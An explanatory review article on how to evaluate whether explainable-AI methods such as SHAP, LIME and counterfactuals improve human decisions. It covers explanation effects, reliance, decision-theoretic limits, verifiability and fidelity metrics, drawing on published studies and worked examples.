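# What Evidence Shows That an Explained Machine-Learning System Works in Operation

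## What an explanation is and what has to be shown

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from data. It takes in facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and returns an output, such as a score for the risk of default. A large model can use millions of numbers to compute its output, and nobody can follow the computation by reading them. Other models are opaque because their owners keep them secret for commercial reasons. Many systems of both kinds now show an explanation beside each output.

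In this field, an explanation is information that accompanies a model's output, or describes the model as a whole, and is meant to show a person why the model behaves as it does. It is about the model, so an explanation of a high fraud score shows which facts raised the score but not whether the customer committed fraud.

### The main forms of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One method, SHAP, computes these scores as Shapley values, which in game theory are the players' shares of a payoff. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives an example from consumer credit, in which a model has classed a 22-year-old who wants to borrow €3,632 as a good risk. SHAP assigns +0.13 to the size of the loan, which pushes towards "bad risk". It assigns −0.12 to the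 applicant's age, −0.04 to the fact that she rents, and −0.03 each to her sex and to the purpose of the loan, a car. These negative scores push towards "good risk" and outweigh the positive one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another method, LIME, which gets its scores by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that mattered most.

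A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works internally. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues would often give several, because the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change.

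Explanation by similar cases shows the user other examples. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this to a model that reads chest radiographs, retrieving the most similar case with the same prediction and the most similar case with the opposite prediction.

A narrative explanation is prose, now usually written by a language model. Cedro and Martens turn the five credit scores above into a short story, in which the loan amount first raises a concern and the applicant's age then offsets it. Language models write fluently but are hard to control, and they sometimes invent things. Even this careful story adds a beginning and an end to five scores that, as terms in a sum, have no order.

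Finally, some models are simple enough to read directly, so the model itself serves as the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that predicts whether the police will rearrest a released prisoner, using three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors.

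### Three claims in one phrase

A company that sells such a system may advertise "explainable AI that improves decisions". The phrase can mean that the system produces explanations, which anyone can check by looking at the screen. It can also mean that the model, the people and the procedure together do their real job with few errors, good outcomes, and little time or money. How well they do this is the system's operational performance, and checking it requires records of results. Or the phrase can mean that the system performs well *because of* its explanations.

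Only this last reading attributes anything to the explanation. It is a causal claim about what would happen if someone removed the explanation and left everything else, including the prediction, in place. Guo and colleagues define this explanation effect as *B* − *B*₀, where *B* is the average score of decision-makers who see the case, the model's prediction and the explanation, and *B*₀ is their average score when they see only the case and the prediction. The effect can be negative. Showing the prediction without an explanation is called AI-only support, and a study that lacks this arrangement cannot measure the effect.

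*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) shows why a study of explanations needs a comparison group that sees only predictions. In the experiment, 300 online workers each made 50 judgments, either about whether a defendant would reoffend or about whether a person's income was above a threshold. Some saw no AI output, some saw a prediction, and some saw a prediction with a rule that explained it. On the income task, people with explained predictions were clearly more accurate than people without AI, but so were people with predictions alone, and the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the groups differed significantly. Without the prediction-only group, Alufaisan and colleagues write, "a reasonable but flawed inference would have been that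 explainable AI enhances decisions". Their result is typical, since the average gain from adding explanations to predictions is small across experiments, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found none.

### A worked example: fraud review

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online retailer screens payments. A model scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000 for the risk of fraud. The system approves transactions below 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review the uncertain ones in between. An analyst sees the addresses, the goods, the customer's device and the card's history, along with the model's score and perhaps an explanation of it.

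Suppose a retailer of this kind tries four arrangements on its review cases. The numbers are invented, and the retailer has enough cases to rule out chance.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts alone | 80% |
| Model alone | 88% |
| Analysts who see the prediction | 87% |
| Analysts who see the prediction and an explanation | 88% |

The retailer's analysts score 80% on their own, 87% with the model's prediction, and 88% with both the prediction and its explanation. The retailer can truthfully announce that its analysts are 8 points better with explainable AI, but 7 of those points come from the prediction and 1 from the explanation. The model also scores 88% without the analysts, so the team does no better than the software alone.

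A person and a model achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated eight earlier studies in which explained AI had helped people. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

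Whether the 1-point difference matters depends on why the analysts are there. If a law or a company rule requires a person to decide, the retailer should compare 87% with 88%, and ten fewer mistakes in every thousand reviews may well be worth the time analysts spend reading explanations. If the model may decide alone, the retailer can get the same accuracy without the analysts.

The totals also hide how the analysts arrived at them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the standard terms: over-reliance is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Take 1,000 review cases, of which the model gets 880 right and 120 wrong, and fill in the rest like this:

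| | Right advice accepted (of 880) | Wrong advice overruled (of 120) | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 830 | 40 | 870 |
| Prediction and explanation | 850 | 30 | 880 |

Under-reliance has fallen from 50 cases to 30, and over-reliance has risen from 80 to 90. The explanation has made the analysts more compliant and worse at catching the model's errors. They make more correct decisions overall only because the model is rarely wrong. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in real experiments with 1,626 people, where explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

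Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which concerns models that learn from lopsided data, has people answer before they see the advice and counts over-reliance only when someone drops a correct first answer for wrong advice. The opposite error is to keep a wrong first answer despite correct advice. When the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of reliance.

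### From the explanation to the outcome

An explanation helps in the way its designers intend only if it is accurate, the user understands it and acts on it, the user's decisions improve, and better decisions lead to better outcomes. Any of these conditions can fail. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early version of this sequence as a hypothesis, with separate measures for each stage. In that version, a good explanation improves the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works), and a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance.

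An explanation's accuracy, called fidelity or faithfulness in the field, is how well it describes what the model computes. Rudin argues that any explanation built after the fact for an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself and would make the original unnecessary. If a simplified stand-in agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%. Even a stand-in that matched every output could still misdescribe how the model reaches them. In American crime data, race correlates with age and criminal record, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it.

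An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader understand the system. Rudin presents two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They show where in the image the network found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence. Users may not notice that this information is missing, so Hoffman and colleagues distinguish satisfaction, the feeling of having understood, from the user's actual mental model.

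Understanding an explanation has no effect on outcomes until the user acts on it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system, and catalogued 60 actions that depended on 12 kinds of information. Some were concrete, such as calling the pharmacist. Others were changes of mind. One doctor, when pressed for an action, could only offer "I think I would trust the application more". A user who has no time, no authority or no alternative may understand an explanation perfectly and still do nothing differently.

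The action may also be wrong. The compliant analysts in the fraud example acted on their explanations and let more of the model's errors through. Analysts also make the opposite mistake. One might overrule a model that had found a real pattern because the score rests on something that looks silly, such as the hour of the purchase.

More accurate decisions may not improve outcomes much. Mansi and colleagues distinguish outputs, decisions and outcomes with a medical example: the model's output is a 30 mg dose, the doctor's decision is to prescribe 50 mg, and the outcome is that the patient has less pain. When Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts the model's score, but not yet an explanation, the analysts' accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%. The share of possible revenue that the retailer lost to wrong decisions fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a change that could easily be chance. The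 analysts blocked fewer honest customers but missed about as much fraud as before, and missed fraud costs the retailer more.

An explanation can also help without going through this chain. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which LIME's highlighting of words improved people's accuracy by about 10 points, while highlighting random words improved it by about 7. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. The gain with LIME is an explanation effect by the definition above, but most of it does not come from what the explanation reveals about the model. Measuring the part that does requires a further comparison, with a dummy explanation.

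### Who uses the explanation

So far, the person who benefits from an explanation has been a user with a case to decide, but other people use explanations too. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a review of what different people need from interpretable models, lists debugging a model and detecting discriminatory behaviour among those needs.

A developer can use an explanation to repair the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) recounts a well-known demonstration in which a classifier sorted online posts into "Christian" and "Atheism" with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME's word scores revealed a quirk of the dataset that made the task far easier than it would be elsewhere. A developer who sees this can clean the data and retrain. Rudin similarly reports that, in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by 1% at most,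 while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

An auditor can use an explanation to reach a finding about a model that somebody else built. Guo and colleagues tested this by having an auditor judge whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Explanations drawn from the model's internal features raised the auditor's accuracy by up to 4 points, though the auditor was a language model standing in for a person.

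Each of these routes needs its own comparison. A repaired model may serve users who never see an explanation, and in the fraud table the whole improvement would then be counted as an effect of the prediction. Measuring the explanation's effect would require comparing developers who have explanations with developers who have the same data, tests and time but no explanations. For auditors, the measure is how many true faults they find and how many false alarms they raise.

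### Three levels of evaluation

The practice of separating tests of an explanation from tests of what people achieve with it goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on real tasks, for example doctors who make diagnoses.
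- *Human-grounded* evaluation puts people, often without special training, on simplified tasks. A common one is to show someone an input and an explanation and ask what the model's output will be, whether or not that output is correct.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. It scores a formal property, such as how few inputs a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim saw a place for all of these tests. Tests without people suit a method that is still immature, or a property that earlier human experiments have already shown to matter. But scores from these tests are a substitute for measuring operational performance, as is people's success at guessing the model's output. The scores bear on whether an explanation is accurate and the guesses on whether people understand it, but neither measures the decisions or outcomes that follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim held that only the test on the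 real task "gives strong evidence of success".

A test with real users and a real task can still omit the comparison needed to isolate the effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a study in which five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with an explained model than with their own knowledge alone. But none of them worked with the model's predictions without the explanations, so the study provides no evidence about what the explanations added.

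## What theory says an explanation can add

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can set an upper limit on the explanation effect before anyone runs an experiment. If people already decide almost as well as the facts allow, no explanation can improve their decisions much. Guo and colleagues calculate this limit by treating an explanation as additional information for a decision-maker and valuing it by how much it improves the decision.

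### Setting up the decision

One example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The possible *actions* are to do the biopsy or not. The *state* is whether the patient has the disease, which the doctor doesn't know. The *utility* is a score for each combination of action and state. The *signals* are what the doctor can see before deciding: the patient's features (such as a chest radiograph), the model's prediction, and perhaps an explanation. The calculation also needs the probability of each combination of signals and state, which researchers estimate from past cases.

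Suppose that a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and that doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. The expected score of a biopsy is then simply the patient's risk, so a biopsy is the better choice whenever the risk is above 0.5. Suppose also that 30% of patients have the disease, and that the features divide patients into two groups. A quarter of them have a risk of 0.8, and the rest have a risk of about 0.13. (These numbers are invented.)

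A doctor who ignores the features has to treat everyone alike. Doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.3 on average and doing none scores 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5. A doctor who makes perfect use of the features biopsies only the high-risk quarter and scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575, which is the highest average score anyone can achieve with the same information.

Suppose a more ordinary doctor sees the features and the prediction but no explanation. This doctor does a biopsy on 60% of the high-risk patients and on nobody else, and is no better than chance at picking the high-risk patients who are really ill. That is 15% of all patients, so the average score is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.545. Out of every 1,000 patients, the doctor misses 100 who should have had a biopsy and loses 0.3 on each. This lowers the average score by 0.03, which is the most that any explanation could add.

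### Three values of an explanation

The *theoretical value* is the best score achievable with the features minus the baseline, here 0.575 − 0.5 = 0.075. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation method.

The *human-complementary value* is the part of the theoretical value that people's own decisions do not already capture. Guo and colleagues calculate it by taking the best achievable score and subtracting the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the doctor's decisions. In the example, that reasoner could do no better than copy the doctor, so the value is 0.575 − 0.545 = 0.03.

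The human-complementary value can mislead when people use good information badly. If a confused doctor did biopsies on all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones, an ideal reasoner would reverse every decision and score 0.575. The human-complementary value would then be zero, although the doctor would have much to gain. A safer ceiling on that gain is the best achievable score minus the person's own score.

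The *behavioural value* is the explanation effect, which only an experiment can measure. The table gives two ways the doctor in the example might respond to an explanation.

| Who gets a biopsy | Average score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of high-risk patients (no explanation) | 0.545 | |
| 80% of high-risk patients | 0.560 | +0.015 |
| 80% of high-risk and 5% of low-risk patients | 0.546 | +0.001 |
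| All high-risk patients (best achievable) | 0.575 | +0.030 |

A small rise in needless biopsies wipes out nearly all the benefit, because the low-risk group is three times as large.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The best achievable score of 0.575 is calculated without any explanation, and adding one would not change it. Guo and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction gets the same average score with or without an explanation. If *R* is the best achievable average score, *X* the features, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation, then *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

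The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, but the idea is simple. A method such as SHAP is a fixed procedure that computes scores from the features and the prediction. An ideal reasoner with the same inputs and unlimited computing power could work out those scores alone, so seeing them adds no information. The prediction itself also adds no information if the reasoner has everything used to produce it. The explanation can't hurt either, since an ideal reasoner is free to ignore it.

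Unlike the ideal reasoner, no real doctor knows exactly how every pattern in the features relates to the disease and reasons without effort or error. An explanation can help only people who fall short of this ideal, so a designer who adds one is assuming that users don't extract all the information in the features. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people perceive the facts imprecisely, and may find a few importance scores easier to read than a whole radiograph. Others form sound beliefs but make careless decisions, and an explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right. A person who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the disease cannot judge an explanation, and can benefit only if it directly states something like the probability that the model is correct.

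The proposition also assumes that the user can see every input the explanation draws on. Suppose the model used a blood test result that the doctor has not seen. The prediction then carries some information about the result, and an explanation that attributes a high predicted risk to the blood test carries more. Even an ideal reasoner could gain from this explanation, but would do at least as well with the result itself, so the obvious remedy is to show it to the doctor.

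The doctor often has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks and talks. The best achievable score would then be too low if it were calculated from the model's inputs alone. Guo and colleagues propose checking whether the inputs and the doctor's decisions together predict the disease better than the inputs alone. If they do, the doctor probably has private information, and the calculation should include the doctor's decisions.

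### Estimates from real data

Guo and colleagues tried the biopsy problem on MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records and chest radiographs. With the utility of no biopsy again set at 0.5, they estimated a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, which would leave plenty of room for explanations to help.

The estimate is more a demonstration than a finding about doctors. The researchers inferred the disease, heart dysfunction, from two blood tests. The decisions came from a rule-based program applied to radiologists' reports, and no doctor decided on a biopsy. The human-complementary value also came out at about 0.12, so the simulated decisions captured almost none of the available information. That may reflect the program's crudeness more than anything radiologists overlook. The estimate also depends on how the researchers grouped the cases. Every radiograph is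 unique, so a reasoner who had memorised the outcome for each one would look perfect. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases and checked that the resulting decisions worked about as well on held-out cases.

Their re-analysis uses decisions by real people from two earlier experiments. One is the fake-review experiment from the previous section, reported in Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. The other is an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The table gives the change in accuracy when people saw an explanation as well as the model's prediction.

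| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake reviews, influential words highlighted | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake reviews, two similar reviews shown | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake reviews, random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews, four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to 2 |
| Beer reviews, four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to 1 |

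People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. They are good at telling whether a review is positive, and almost none of the explanations contained anything useful that their decisions had missed. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure on the book and beer reviews if applied in advance. That is plausible, but they already knew the results and had only two experiments.

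The calculation explains the success with fake reviews less well, since even random highlighting produced most of the gain. Lai and Tan's results suggest that highlighting helped by making people follow the classifier more. Their classifier was far more accurate than people, so anything that had this effect would have raised people's accuracy. Showing people its prediction improved their accuracy by about 21% relative to no help, and adding a statement of its high accuracy brought the improvement to about 46%. Adding an explanation instead of the statement had a similar effect. Even a statement that the classifier's accuracy was poor made people trust its predictions more than no statement did.

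A better use of the theory may be to build explanations around what people miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, adapted SHAP to score each feature by how much it contributes to the information that human decisions lack. An online experiment measured how much AI assistance reduced people's errors compared with working without AI. The reduction was larger for people who saw these scores alongside ordinary SHAP than for those who saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation. Proposition 1 still holds, because an ideal reasoner, unlike ordinary people, would already know what people tend to overlook.

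### Explanations that let the user check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler theory of when explanations help. It argues that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the user verify the model's answer, and that how the model arrived at the answer hardly matters.

Their main example is a maze. The model predicts whether there is a way through and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn one in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The user can accept the answer when the path is valid, and needs to solve the maze only when it isn't. The person and the model together can then do better than either alone, even if the model is often wrong. The check can only confirm a "yes", since a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one.

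Highlighted text can work in the same way. If a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can verify the answer by reading the highlighted words. But if a model calls a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the user can't tell from the highlight whether the model is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Both explanations highlight influential words, so the difference can't come from the type of explanation.

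Most explanations in the research literature are like the film review. Defenders of these explanations hope that users will at least notice when the model's reasoning is bad, but Fok and Weld see two obstacles. A model often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible, and it can also be right for a silly reason, in which case a user who rejects the answer makes things worse. Even a user who rejects only the reasoning still has to solve the problem from scratch.

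As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let the person verify the model's prediction, and in all five the person and model together outperformed either one alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and the team outperformed both in only three. In those three, people who saw only predictions and confidence scores also outperformed both.

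The pattern is striking, but I would not put much weight on its neatness, because they classified the results themselves when those results were already public. They also count only complementary performance, which differs from the explanation effect. They list the fake-review experiment as a failure because its participants did worse than the classifier alone, even though the explanations made them more accurate.

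Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can improve decisions even if it doesn't let anyone check the answer. For instance, a warning that the model is unreliable gives no information about the particular case, but it may prompt a doctor to rely on what they know about the patient. This objection seems right, and the fake-review results are another counterexample. Verifiability is still a good guide to when a person and a model together can outperform the better of the two.

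*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The group with explanations was the fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for the group with paragraphs and 46 for the group with the article. But it accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. The reported averages imply that the group with explanations caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 75% for the group with the article and 80% for the group with paragraphs.

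This is what Fok and Weld would expect, since a paragraph from the source lets people check an answer, while an argument for it only encourages them to accept it. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly, because people with explanations rarely rejected a right answer. The experiment had no group that saw the answers without any support, so it can compare the aids with each other but cannot measure what any of them added.

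In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), explaining an AI's reasoning added little when people could check its verdicts themselves. The 208 participants saw the AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw a prose explanation. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the explanations made no significant difference to this. The explanations did make people read less, with 55–57% of those who saw one opening all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

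If Fok and Weld are right, the most useful thing to show with a prediction is often evidence about the case, such as a source paragraph or a test result, even if that evidence doesn't explain the model.

### What attribution scores can reveal about a model

Even if knowing a model's reasons would help, common explanations may not provide that knowledge. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

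The result covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some reference cases. It is *linear* if, when one model is the sum of others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

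Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default from income alone. It gives an applicant a risk of 0.6, and its average over the reference cases is 0.4, so by completeness the score for income must be +0.2. The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would lower the estimated risk. Two models could both give this applicant 0.6 and average 0.4, even though a slightly higher income would lower the estimate in one and raise it in the other. Since both models give income a score of +0.2, any rule for getting an answer from the score gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

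The construction needs models flexible enough to bend one way near the applicant and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, but straight-line models do not. An applicant who knows that the model is a straight line and that their income is below average can infer from a score of +0.2 that more income means less risk. The theorem shows that SHAP scores alone cannot guarantee a right answer, but it doesn't show that they mislead people about every neural network.

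The same limit applies to checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore, and to advising people on what to change to get a better result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions more directly, by deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. The applicant's question can be answered by running the model once more with a higher income.

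Even importance scores that describe the model correctly can mislead someone who reads them as facts about the world. For example, if a thermometer reads too high in hot rooms, a model might use room temperature to correct the reading when it estimates whether a patient has a fever. Room temperature improves the estimate but doesn't predict fever on its own. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressor variables. A doctor could wrongly conclude from such a score that hot rooms prevent fever.

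### Deciding whether a trial is worth running

The most practical use of the theory is to rule out, before paying for a trial, tasks where an explanation could add little. If the doctor in the biopsy example already did biopsies on 95% of the high-risk patients, the average score would be 0.571 and any explanation could add at most 0.004. A hospital could calculate this from past cases and a record of the doctor's decisions, without building an explanation.

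Such a verdict depends on the utility used to calculate it. A calculation that counts only correct decisions leaves out any time an explanation saves, and Irons and colleagues found large differences in speed where overall accuracy barely differed. A calculation also sets the ceiling on an explanation's value too low if it omits information that the doctor has but the model lacks.

A high ceiling proves much less than a low one, because it shows only that better decisions are possible. The doctor who passes over 100 high-risk patients might read the explanation and still pass over them, or start doing needless biopsies on everyone else. Calculations about an ideal reasoner can't determine what the doctor will do, because real people respond to things an ideal reasoner would ignore, such as randomly highlighted words.

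## Fidelity scores, simulated users and user ratings

An experiment on real decisions requires people, cases with known answers and a lot of time, so researchers often use easier measures. They compute how closely an explanation matches the model, ask people to guess the model's output, or ask users whether they trust the system. Some now use a language model to simulate the user. These measures are evidence about operational performance only if they predict it, and few researchers have checked whether they do.

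Even in medicine, many explanations are not tested with users. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in their last round of selection. They rejected 84 for having no evaluation with users and another 39 for not evaluating the explanation.

### Deletion, stability and sparsity

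The usual fidelity score for a feature attribution comes from a deletion test. If the attribution has picked out the inputs that matter to the model, taking those inputs away should quickly leave the model unsure. The tester removes inputs one at a time, starting with the one the attribution scores highest, and records the model's uncertainty after each removal. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it finds two outcomes equally likely. For a model with *n* inputs, the score is

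*D* = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ (*H*ₖ − *H*₀) / (*H*ₙ − *H*₀)

where *H*₀ is the uncertainty with every input in place, *H*ₖ is the uncertainty after *k* removals, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n*. Each term is the share of the total rise in uncertainty that has happened by that point. A low score is good, because it means that the uncertainty rose early.

Take a fraud model with four inputs, whose uncertainty is 0.2 when it has all four and 1.0 when it has none. Two explanations rank the inputs in opposite orders. (The numbers are invented.)

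| | Uncertainty after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Share of the total rise | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation A | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.19 |
| Explanation B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.56 |

Explanation A put the important inputs first, so it gets the better score.

A stability score is the change in an explanation divided by the change in the model's output after a small change to the inputs. A low value means that similar cases get similar explanations. A sparsity score measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. One such score is the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single input has all the weight and 2 if four inputs share it equally.

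None of these formulas includes the correct answer to the case, so an explanation can score well when the model is wrong. Only data on people can show whether good scores usually accompany good decisions.

### An audit of eight kinds of Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with the reactions of people reviewing cases. The researchers work at the University of Porto and at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

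They tested eight versions of Shapley values. To compute a Shapley value, a program has to work out what the model would output without some of its inputs. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the program substitutes other values, and the versions differ in which values they substitute.

Thirty-seven people reviewed cases from five datasets: pregnancy risk, German consumer credit, American home-equity loans, personal income, and card payments from a real fraud system. The screen showed the model's risk score, the raw data, and a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short sentences generated from those values. The control condition had no explanation. Participants marked each case as risky or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each person saw several versions in random order, without knowing which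 one they were seeing. Together they completed 3,735 reviews.

The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| What fills the blanks | Deletion score (low is good) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
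| The average value | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from one random past case | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each value from a different past case | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar past cases | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the model's answer | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Past cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

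No version reliably improved accuracy or saved time on a typical case, and the slowest added about 16% to the time. Confidence clearly rose with three versions, but none of the three made people noticeably more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that confidence rose "consistently", which is a little strong because the values in that column start near 1.02.

The scores poorly predicted how people rated the explanations. The version that fills blanks with zeros had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. The version in the bottom row gave the sparsest explanations, and people found it confusing too. When the researchers analysed individual cases, controlling for case difficulty and reviewer experience, none of the standard scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although designers usually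 assume that a short explanation is easier to use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the scores are "decoupled" from both clarity and usefulness for decisions. Their evidence is good for clarity but much weaker for usefulness, because they tested the scores against clarity and confidence, not against accuracy. Testing them against accuracy would have been hard with these data, because if eight explanations all have about the same effect on accuracy, no score can predict which will do best.

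The accuracy estimates are also rough. For the zero version, the odds ratio is 1.04, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. If people get 80% of cases right without an explanation, that interval corresponds to between 74% and 86% with one. The audit could therefore have missed a difference large enough to matter to a retailer.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others said they had no special knowledge of the subject they were judging. All eight explanations were reasonable versions of SHAP, with average deletion scores between 0.11 and 0.20. The audit therefore did not test whether a badly unfaithful explanation would do harm, but it does show that a developer choosing between such versions gains little by picking the one with the best score.

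### Guessing what the model will output

Another common substitute is the guessing task, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this task with real decisions, using nearly the same materials, to check whether its results carry over.

For each of 24 photographs of meals, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The list let a user see, for instance, that the AI had mistaken beets for bacon.

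In the guessing experiment, 183 online workers were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 others judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen of them had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations that used photographs for half of the session and ingredients for the other half.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
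| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing task: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Guessing task: share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

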